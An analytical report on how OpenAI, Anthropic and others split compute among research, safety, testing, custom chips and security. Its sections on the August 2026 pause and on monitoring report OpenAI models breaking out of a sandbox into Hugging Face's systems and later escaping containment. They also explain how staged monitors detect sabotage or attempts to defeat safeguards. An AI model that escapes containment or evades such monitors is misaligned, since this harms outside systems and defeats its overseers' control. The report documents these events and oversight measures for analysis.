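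Anthropic's allocation of compute moved the other way. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Gan calculates from the prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent.

| Developer | Period | Use | Share of compute spending |
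|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Research and development | About 75% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Research and development | About 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Research and development | About 60% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Everything except paying customers | At least 62% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Everything except paying customers | At least 73% |

"Everything except paying customers" includes people who use Claude free and Anthropic's own staff, so research may have received well under 73 per cent. Press reports put spending on research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion in the same six months, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so the figure probably includes other costs. Safety research is counted within research and development in every row, so the table can't show whether it gained or lost.

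Anthropic's figures for research as a whole are evidence against the idea that urgent demand takes priority over research, because its customers were running into usage limits at the time. Gan concludes that Anthropic probably values an hour of research compute more than the revenue that hour would bring in from customers, partly because research keeps the company ahead of its rivals. The prospectus describes Anthropic as "first and foremost a research lab".

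AI itself may have made research compute more valuable. Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because they can't find out which of their ideas work without running experiments. One version of the argument makes software progress proportional to

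L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. If AI doubles L, an extra chip-hour of research yields 46 per cent more progress than before. The company would have to double C before the gain from one more chip-hour fell back to its old level. A better model therefore makes chips more valuable to researchers as well as to customers, and a shortage needn't shift the balance towards customers.

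Claude can speed up safety researchers in the same way. Their experiments also become more worthwhile, but managers still have no sales figure or test score that measures most of the benefit.

### Safety's share of research compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development that AI carried out used about 12 per cent in the same week.

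If research took 73 per cent of all compute and that week was typical, safety received about 4.4 per cent of the total. That share is close to the 5 per cent Gan assumed as a starting point, and would have cost about $390 million over the first half of the year.

Gan notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for the estimate. Labelling is difficult because some experiments make a model both safer and more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can reduce harm and improve the product. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose compute as one of its published measures partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can count chip-hours but must judge which of them were for safety.

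Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training the newest models, so the 6 per cent may understate the company's effort. For example, someone who studies a small part of a model for a month may use very few chips. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show whether its safety researchers had all the compute they could have used well.

A single week can't show a trend either. However, Anthropic's compute has grown so fast that the amount going to safety has probably risen. Gan reports that the company's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. If research took 62 per cent of the first figure and 73 per cent of the second, research spending rose from about $0.86 billion to $4.06 billion. A six per cent share for safety would be $244 million of the later amount, which equals 28 per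 cent of all research spending a year earlier. Safety spending would therefore have fallen only if safety took more than 28 per cent of research compute in mid-2025, which seems unlikely.

Growth has therefore probably paid for more safety research at Anthropic, as people who think growth helps long-term work would expect. But safety's share of research compute could still have fallen sharply. If it was 12 per cent a year earlier, it has since halved, even though spending on safety more than doubled.

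Spending kept rising after July. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A second week of figures, labelled the same way, would be much more informative than the first.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve compute for safety research. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems that might be smarter than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

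OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024, just after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all six said the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. In 2026 the New Yorker reported a figure of 1 to 2 per cent.

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20 per cent. The team considered several widely different readings. The last column of this table compares each one with OpenAI's total capacity in May 2024. The comparison assumes that OpenAI had secured 0.2 gigawatts by July 2023, roughly its capacity at the end of that year, and had about 0.3 gigawatts by May 2024.

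| Reading of the pledge | Compute each year, as a share of the July 2023 amount | Share of all OpenAI's compute in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | About 13% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | About 3% |
| 20% in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1–2% for three years, then 14–17% | About 1% |

The New Yorker's figure fits only the last reading. On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team, because most of the compute wasn't due until the year ending in July 2027. Few people who read the 2023 announcement would have expected the team to get so little compute at the start.

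The words "to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. They tied the amount to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge shrank as a share of the total whenever the company added chips. With a base of 0.2 gigawatts, even the most generous reading of the pledge came to about 2 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

In the summer of 2024, after five US senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge, the company replied that the 20 per cent had always been for safety work across the whole company. But the announcement had promised the compute to the effort to control superintelligent systems. Under the broader interpretation, OpenAI could count pre-release tests, or training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, towards the pledge, though it would have done much of that work anyway.

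### Why the team's requests failed

OpenAI's managers set compute budgets every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests for it. The vice-president of research delivered the refusals, and the chief technology officer helped make the decisions.

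The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The six sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision, and that OpenAI had never used it and was changing the paperwork. However, people who speak despite these risks may be the angriest, and former colleagues can repeat one another's version of events.

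Leike wrote publicly, under his own name, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which makes the main claim easier to believe. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and in its reply to the senators it defended a different reading of the pledge. The team therefore very likely received far less than 20 per cent. The figure of 1 to 2 per cent is less certain, because members of a small team may not know how much compute the rest of the company has.

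The refusals are harder to explain. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and soon had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work. The sources said his absence left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments over compute.

However, OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its paid ChatGPT plan in November 2023 because it lacked capacity. Demand surged and the team lost a powerful sponsor at almost the same time, so either could have caused the refusals. The sixth source said that the problems had existed from the start. If so, neither event explains the team's original shortage of compute, though both may have made it worse.

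A comparison with other teams would help explain why the safety team didn't get the compute it asked for. If OpenAI refused most requests for extra compute that winter, the shortage was probably to blame. If capability researchers usually got what they asked for, managers thought the safety team's work mattered less. Kahn's sources described only one side of this comparison.

On balance, OpenAI's priorities explain the case better than customer demand does. Senior managers who knew about the pledge made the decisions, not a junior manager trying to meet a revenue target. A temporary surge in demand would have been a reason to postpone the team's compute until more chips arrived, but OpenAI closed the team in a year when its capacity tripled. The company might reply that 25 people couldn't have used a fifth of its compute well, but that would have been a good reason to hire more researchers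 or revise the pledge openly.

After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. This was a move away from exploratory safety research and towards work with earlier, more visible results, which managers should find the easiest safety work to defend.

### Less time for testing

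Pre-release testing was also under pressure, though probably more from a lack of time than a lack of chips. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week that spring. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4.

The compute used to test a model costs little compared with delaying its release. Suppose a set of tests needs 100,000 chip-hours that could each earn $3 from customers. Running the tests costs the company $300,000 in lost sales. If the new model will bring in an extra $5 million a day, delaying its release by ten days for more testing costs another $50 million. Cheaper chips would barely change the total, but a company with no close rival could wait without losing many customers for good.

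Competition is therefore the more likely reason for shorter tests. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, and people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition for the rush. A compute shortage may even have helped testing at times, since a company without enough chips to launch a model has less reason to hurry.

Tests can take fewer days without becoming less thorough. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. A developer that releases a slightly improved model every few months can also reuse earlier results. But automated tests mostly look for problems someone has already thought of. One person who worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. A week of testing might have missed them.

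### Products that OpenAI postponed

Products compete for the same chips and engineers, so the ones a developer drops are a clue to what it values. In early December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to put off other projects, including advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

OpenAI's decision to postpone advertising suggests that it wasn't trying to earn as much as possible from scarce resources straight away. Google had released its Gemini 3 model a few weeks earlier to strong reviews, and Altman was worried about losing ChatGPT's lead. The episode is one of the clearest examples of pressure from a rival determining which projects go ahead. It is weaker evidence about chip shortages, because the memo mostly moved people and management attention between projects.

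In the spring of 2025, demand for ChatGPT's new image generator took compute from research at OpenAI. Far more people used the generator than the company had expected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the company had borrowed compute from research and slowed down some features to cope.

The word "borrowed" implies that the researchers got the chips back, but pausing an experiment for a month delays everything that depends on it. Altman didn't say in his remark which researchers had to wait. If he was describing a loan of a few weeks, it seems more like a sensible short postponement than a lasting cut.

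### The August 2026 pause

In the summer of 2026, two events led OpenAI to hold back capability research for the sake of safety. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when they broke out of a sandbox, or closed test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in.

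OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, right after the break-in, the company halted runs in its research clusters that used its most advanced models and could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published the account on August 18.

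According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), many other research jobs involving Astra or hacking remained paused until they could meet stricter security rules. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first, so those researchers had priority for at least a few weeks. Mia Glaese, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, 2026).

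Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though in its own account it named the break-in as one of the two developments that made the work more urgent.

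A shortage can make pausing a training run less expensive than it looks. Suppose a run that uses 50,000 chips stops for two weeks, freeing 16.8 million chip-hours. If the chips sit idle and could have earned $3 an hour each, the company loses about $50 million in sales. If it can rent them to customers, it loses almost nothing on the chips, and the main loss is two weeks of progress. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. The company has described "great cost and delays to frontier research", but without a figure for the chips involved, outsiders can't tell how much it gave up.

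Neither customer demand nor rivalry explains the pause well. OpenAI did not stop the research to serve more customers, and it acted alone. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have been tempted to decide that Astra was just below the critical level.

OpenAI's priorities had changed, at least for a time, and the written threshold probably helped because it gave managers a rule to follow when the evidence was uncertain. The company also had selfish reasons to act, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and government restrictions that would have harmed it far more than losing two weeks of training. It had told the White House about its plans in advance (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September,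 OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again after another escape (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI also began to monitor much more of what its models did during research. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on frontier training runs and on models its own staff used, and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. From August, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools that involved its more capable models, and for any other use of Astra with tools.

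The system works in stages to save compute. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, and pass anything worrying to larger AI investigators that use more compute. The investigators check the model's actions and any reasoning they can read for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

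OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, since the model has to produce many attempts before it can learn from them. The percentage applies only to the inference being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's compute.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 of them for work that needs monitoring. Monitoring takes another 8,000 chips, or 8 per cent of the total. If the monitored work grows to 60,000 chips, monitoring takes 12,000, which leaves 28,000 for everything else. In this example, monitoring uses a larger share of compute than Anthropic's safety research probably did in July.

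Constantin reports that OpenAI said it wouldn't charge customers for the monitoring. The company must therefore accept lower profits or take the chips from something else. It could take them from other safety work, especially if managers treat all safety work as a single budget. A developer could then spend more on safety in total while its exploratory research shrank.

Monitoring is also useful sooner than most safety research. It can catch a dangerous action on the day it happens, and OpenAI needed it before it could resume some of its most valuable training. The growth of monitoring shows that a developer will use scarce chips for safety when the danger is immediate and its own research depends on the result, but it is little evidence of how the same developer treats research that may be useful in three years.

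People at Anthropic review only a small share of the AI agent activity that its automated systems flag. Its monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system reviews what agents have already done and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. It passes only the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers, or about one in 2,000. If the number of marked transcripts doubled and people still read 50, they would see one in 4,000. More chips would help the automated checks keep up, but human review depends on how many trained people the company has.

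### Delays at Anthropic

According to Gan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has released some models late, or restricted who could use them at first, to give its safeguards time to catch up. Companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so this claim deserves more weight than one in a blog post.

A company that is short of compute has a second reason for a limited release, because serving a few chosen customers takes fewer chips than serving the general public. Anthropic had described Claude Mythos as "very expensive". Suppose each request to a new model takes five times as much compute as a request to the old one. The company would need five times as many chips if every customer switched, but 1.4 times as many if only a tenth could. Safety and scarcity are then both reasons for a limited release, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

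The timing of a wider release could help show whether Anthropic limited access mainly for safety or because it lacked computing capacity. If safety was the main reason, access should widen once the safeguards work, even if chips are still scarce. If capacity was the main reason, access should widen when a new data centre opens or engineers find a way to run the model on fewer chips.

A delayed release also doesn't have to slow research. While customers wait, the company's staff can use the finished model to write code and run experiments, and its researchers can begin work on the next one. Public evidence for delayed training at Anthropic in 2026 is much weaker than the evidence for delayed releases. In February Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, and in August it said it didn't need to slow down. Its spending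 on compute kept rising into the autumn, but that alone doesn't rule out a delay, because most of its contracts require payment whether or not a training run goes ahead.

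## Whether shortages delay or speed up custom chips

A shortage of computing capacity could delay custom chip projects or prompt developers to start more of them. A developer that starts designing its own chip during a shortage will wait more than a year before it can use the chip to serve customers. But the shortage is also a good reason to start, because a better chip could process more requests for the same money and electricity.

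### From design to working chips

Engineers first choose which calculations the chip should do well, then design its circuits. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) explains that they test the design in simulation and later on an FPGA, a chip that can imitate other chips. When they are satisfied, they send the design to a factory, a step called tape-out. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* reports that this costs tens of millions of dollars and typically takes about six months, unless the company pays for faster manufacturing. If the first chips don't work, the engineers have to find the fault and tape out again.

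Meanwhile, programmers write the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Design and testing before tape-out | Nine months for OpenAI's first chip, which was unusually fast |
| Making the first chips | About six months |
| Testing them and correcting faults | About six more months for each new tape-out |
| Software | Alongside the other stages |
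| Volume production and installation | About six months planned for OpenAI's first chip, after its unveiling |

Industry sources put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*. The company pays most of this before it has a chip it can use. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on chip design, gives the cost of each chip as

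R + F / V

where R is the cost of making one more chip, F is the fixed cost and V is the number of chips. A fixed cost of $500 million adds $50,000 to each chip if the company makes 10,000 of them, but only $500 if it makes a million.

### What a year's delay does to the return

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 new chips a year and spends $500 million designing its own. Each custom chip made in the first year saves $8,000 over its lifetime compared with buying a chip from Nvidia. Nvidia keeps improving its products, so the saving falls to $5,000 for chips made in the second year and $2,000 in the third, after which the design is obsolete. The project breaks even after 62,500 chips, or seven and a half months of production.

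If the chip is a year late, the company misses the year with the largest saving. It also spends another $100 million on its chip team for the extra year.

| Delay | Custom chips made | Total saving | Fixed cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| One year | 200,000 | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Two years | 100,000 | $0.2 billion | $0.7 billion | –$0.5 billion |

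A one-year delay eliminates 90 per cent of the project's gain and raises its break-even point to 150,000 chips. Moving chip engineers to other work for a few months may therefore cost far more than their salaries for that time.

A shortage gives a company more to gain from custom chips if they add to its supply. In the earlier example, a chip-hour cost $1 and earned $3 from customers, so an additional chip would bring in about $17,500 a year more than it cost. But a custom chip may only replace another chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Microsoft's latest custom chip. If TSMC's factories are full, a new design increases the industry's total computing capacity only if it does more with the same factory space, memory or electricity. Anthropic may instead use Samsung, which has a much smaller share of the contract chipmaking market.

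The size of the developer matters too. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) estimated a fixed cost of only $35 million for a custom chip made with older manufacturing technology, and put the cost of running ChatGPT on GPUs at $255 million a year. A chip that produced about 14 per cent more tokens per dollar would have covered its design cost within a year. If the design had cost $500 million, no chip could have covered it in that time, because the design would have cost almost twice the annual GPU bill.

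Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or $4.8 billion a year at that rate. A custom chip that cost $500 million to develop would pay for itself in a year if it did all this work about 10 per cent more cheaply.

### Google acts on a forecast

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best-documented case of a feared shortage leading to a custom chip. In *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) write that Google discussed specialised chips for its data centres as early as 2006. It decided against them because the few programs that could use them could run almost free on spare capacity, and "it's hard to improve on free".

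In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to meet the demand, which would be very expensive with ordinary processors. It began a high-priority project to build its own inference chip, which was running in its data centres 15 months later. In the meantime it bought GPUs for training.

Spare capacity makes it easier for factories to do improvement work, but at Google it had removed the reason to invest in custom chips. The projected demand never fully arrived, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, but Google went ahead anyway. It had designed the chips to run many kinds of neural network, so it could use them for other work, such as search ranking, translation and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and the mistaken forecast did little harm.

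The engineers saved time by keeping the chip simple. It plugged into existing servers, which sent it instructions, and the engineers left out one promising feature because it would have delayed deployment. *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, a set of Google slides from Hot Chips, shows that the 15 months covered everything from inventing the design and its software to deployment. A chip for training large models in 2026 would be far more complicated, so 15 months is probably close to the shortest time a new team could hope for.

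Google was still making the first TPU in late 2014 when it realised that training had become the limit on producing new models, so it began a second chip, TPUv2, that could also train them.

TPUv3 is the clearest example of urgent work taking engineers away from a later chip. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recalls that most of the team was busy getting TPUv2 working, so they could make only limited changes to TPUv3's logic. The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google’s TPU Design Team* describes TPUv3 as a deliberate reuse of work the team had already done, which is compatible with Jouppi's account. Even with these limited changes, TPUv3 had twice as many matrix units per chip as TPUv2, ran about a third faster and came in systems with four times as many chips, so a full system was about ten times as powerful.

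### OpenAI keeps going through its shortages

OpenAI had about 20 chip engineers in October 2024 and hoped to have its first chip by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). It had considered building factories but decided they would cost too much and take too long. With the chip company Broadcom, it unveiled an inference chip called Jalapeño on June 24, 2026. *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the chip ran at its intended speed and power in early lab tests, and that OpenAI planned to start deploying it by the end of the year.

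OpenAI advertised the chip as "developed from design to production in nine months", with help from its own models, but that period ended at tape-out, before volume production. Even if the first deployment is on time, it will come 26 months after the report of the 20-person team.

OpenAI continued the project while it was short of compute. If the first chips took the usual six months to make, the nine months of design began by about March 2025, shortly before demand for ChatGPT's image generator took compute from OpenAI's researchers. The project also continued through the "code red" of December 2025, and the chip was ready to show six months later. In December 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to put Jalapeño chips in a data centre owned by SB Energy.

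Demand may have influenced what kind of chip OpenAI built. In early 2025, DatacenterDynamics described OpenAI's first design as a training chip, but Jalapeño is for inference. Either the early reports were wrong or OpenAI changed its plans. A change would make sense for a company with more customers than it could serve, since an inference chip directly adds capacity to serve them.

### Anthropic starts during a shortage

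Reuters reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was considering its own chips. The company confirmed on August 5 that it was building a design team. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*, describes this as a response to a shortage of processors. Anthropic itself explained that designing chips and models together would let Claude run faster and more efficiently at the scale customers needed. It gave no timetable and planned to keep using chips from other companies.

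Amir Salek, who helped develop Google's first TPU, joined Anthropic later that month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). In November the chip team had 15 people and was using Claude to speed up the design, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026).

Fifteen people is a small team for designing a chip. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) estimates that designing an inference chip takes about 65 engineer-years. That would take fifteen people more than four years, though Claude, new recruits and an outside partner could shorten this a lot. Anthropic has begun a chip project during a shortage, but it hasn't yet shown that the project will keep its engineers and funding until it produces a chip.

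### Why chips arrive late or not at all

Meta's first attempt at a custom inference chip failed for technical reasons. Reuters reported that Meta abandoned the chip after it did badly in a small test deployment, and in 2022 ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Urgent demand may explain why Meta bought so many GPUs rather than waiting for a second attempt. The purchase postponed Meta's plans for custom chips but didn't end them. Meta later used its own chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and in 2025 it began testing one for training.

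A change in what people wanted from AI hurt Microsoft's first AI chip, the Maia 100. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell* reports that Microsoft developed the chip in 2019 for image processing and was still only testing it internally by mid-2025. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns more generally that a long design cycle and a high fixed cost are dangerous when models change quickly.

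The next chip, code-named Braga, was due in 2025 but slipped by at least six months. Late in development, Microsoft had added features at OpenAI's request, which made the chip unstable in simulations. Managers refused to move the deadline for finishing the design, and engineers resigned under the pressure. TechSpot reports that some teams lost up to 20 per cent of their members.

Demand did contribute to this delay, since OpenAI was an important partner and a heavy user of Microsoft's computing. But Microsoft asked the chip's engineers to do more work in the same time, rather than taking them off the chip to deal with customers. Google's team had also faced a tight deadline, but left features out to meet it.

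| Project | Outcome | Technical problems | Staff problems | Role of urgent demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUv3 | Limited changes | None known | Most engineers busy with TPUv2 | An earlier chip came first |
| Meta's inference chip | Abandoned | Poor test results | None known | May have hurried the switch to Nvidia |
| Microsoft's Braga | At least six months late | Unstable in simulations | Shortages and resignations | A major partner asked for late changes |
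| Microsoft's training chip | Cancelled in early 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Braga, renamed Maia 200, was reaching data centres in Iowa by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026). Microsoft then expanded the programme. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that, from 2027, the company plans to install enough Maia chips to use several gigawatts of power and to make them the main inference system for its own products. Since Microsoft expanded the programme after Braga, it probably does not cut custom hardware whenever it becomes inconvenient.

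### Whether a chip can arrive in time

Counting from the day Anthropic confirmed its team, its first chips would be running in November 2027 if it matched Google's 15 months, or in October 2028 if it took 26 months. Rents for AI chips were already falling in late 2026, so the chips will almost certainly arrive too late to ease the shortage that prompted the project.

A custom chip begun during one shortage could still be useful in a later one. Developers have run short of compute repeatedly since 2023, and a chip begun in the first of those shortages could have been ready for the one in 2026. Anthropic has benefited from chips that other companies began developing much earlier, because it runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Renting such chips gives a developer some of the benefit of custom hardware without the wait, but the owner keeps part of the savings and decides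 who gets the chips.

A custom chip that arrives during a surplus is worth less. Suppose a surplus lowers the price of Nvidia's chips by $3,000 in the example above. The custom chip then saves $5,000 in its first year and $2,000 in its second, and the company stops making it before the third because buying Nvidia's chips has become cheaper. The project gains $200 million if it is on time and loses $400 million if it is a year late. The project may still have helped lower Nvidia's price, since a supplier has a reason to offer better terms to a customer that can make its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has questioned why a company would build a chip that is no better than one it can buy.

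A developer that starts a custom chip only once a shortage hits is therefore betting that another shortage will follow, or that the chip will still save money after prices fall. Google avoided part of this problem by acting on a forecast while it still had spare capacity.

### Whether companies cut custom chips early

The evidence doesn't suggest that custom chips are among the first things companies cut in a shortage. Google and Anthropic began chip projects because they feared or faced a shortage, and OpenAI continued its project through several shortages. Meta and Microsoft had setbacks, but the known causes were mostly technical failures, late changes and resignations. None of these companies is known to have moved its chip designers to urgent work for customers.

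This may be partly because chip designers can't do much about an outage. The programmers who write a chip's software are more likely to be pulled off the project, since they could also make existing chips serve customers more efficiently.

Rivalry, as well as scarcity, could explain the new projects. OpenAI and Anthropic could see what Google had gained from its TPUs, and a developer with cheaper computing can undercut its rivals. Rivalry explains Google's first chip less well, because Google acted on a forecast of its own costs.

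Outsiders also hear mainly about projects that companies start. A developer might be too busy to begin a chip at all, and then there would be no cancellation to report. Anthropic was probably too small to justify a chip until shortly before it began one, so shortages may not explain why it didn't confirm a design team until 2026, after years of heavy demand. Its entire compute bill for 2023 was $433 million, less than the likely cost of designing one advanced chip.

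## Whether security work waits for an incident

Managers can move security engineers to urgent work more easily than they can move chip designers, and they may not discover the harm until an intruder breaks in or an AI model gets out.

### What hardening costs

Much of the burden of security work is inconvenience. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company removed shared services that might have been vulnerable, cut back permanent access rights and separated its networks more strictly. Shared services and permanent access save time. Without them, teams have to run their own copies of a service or ask for permission each time they need access.

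Secrecy also slows people down. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to a Financial Times report cited by Dataconomy. The company also kept some technology on offline computers and required fingerprint scans to enter certain areas. A colleague outside the project who had already solved one of its problems might never have heard that the team was facing it.

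A strict security standard can also reduce the number of chips a developer can use for its newest model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips spread equally across ten data centres, but only six are secure enough to hold the newest model's weights. The other 40,000 chips can run only older models. If each would earn $1 more an hour running the new one, the standard costs the company $960,000 a day. The cost rises when customers are waiting for access to the new model, which is also when managers are most likely to ask for an exception.

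### Which measures take years

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
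|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the best state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

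A company can reach the lower levels fairly quickly. Within weeks or months, it can install software updates, require a second proof of identity at login and delete spare copies of the weights. In 2026 RAND extended the levels to cover the research ideas behind a model, and judged that most leading developers might already have the measures for the lower levels.

Protection against insiders probably takes longer, because it changes how researchers work. The company has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights, and build tools that let everyone else run experiments without copying the weights.

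The top security level requires things a company can't simply buy, such as completely isolated research networks and special hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights. Engineers have to design the hardware, and builders may have to change the data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for this level, calls for "productivity-optimised" rules, since a data centre is of little use to a developer if staff can't work in it.

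A developer that waits for a theft before it starts on the top level will therefore go without protection for years. It may also never notice the theft, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. RAND's researchers point out that most state-backed intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts they interviewed said most state attacks they knew of had never become public.

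### How much a company would choose to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, work out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. In the simplest version of their model, the best amount is

z = (√(α × v × L) − 1) / α

L is the company's loss from a break-in multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and α measures how well the spending works. Spending an extra z lowers the chance of success from v to v / (α × z + 1).

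In one example, L is $400,000, v is 1 and α is 0.00001. The best amount to spend on security is then $100,000, or 25 per cent of the expected loss. Spending that much lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 100 to 50 per cent, which reduces the expected loss by $200,000. Beyond that point, each extra dollar of security prevents less than a dollar of loss.

The formula includes only the company's own loss. Suppose a break-in would cost customers and strangers three times what it would cost the company, which raises the total expected loss to $1.6 million. Spending $300,000 on security would then be best for everyone combined, but the company still spends $100,000. If its own expected loss were $100,000 or less, it would spend nothing, no matter how much others would lose.

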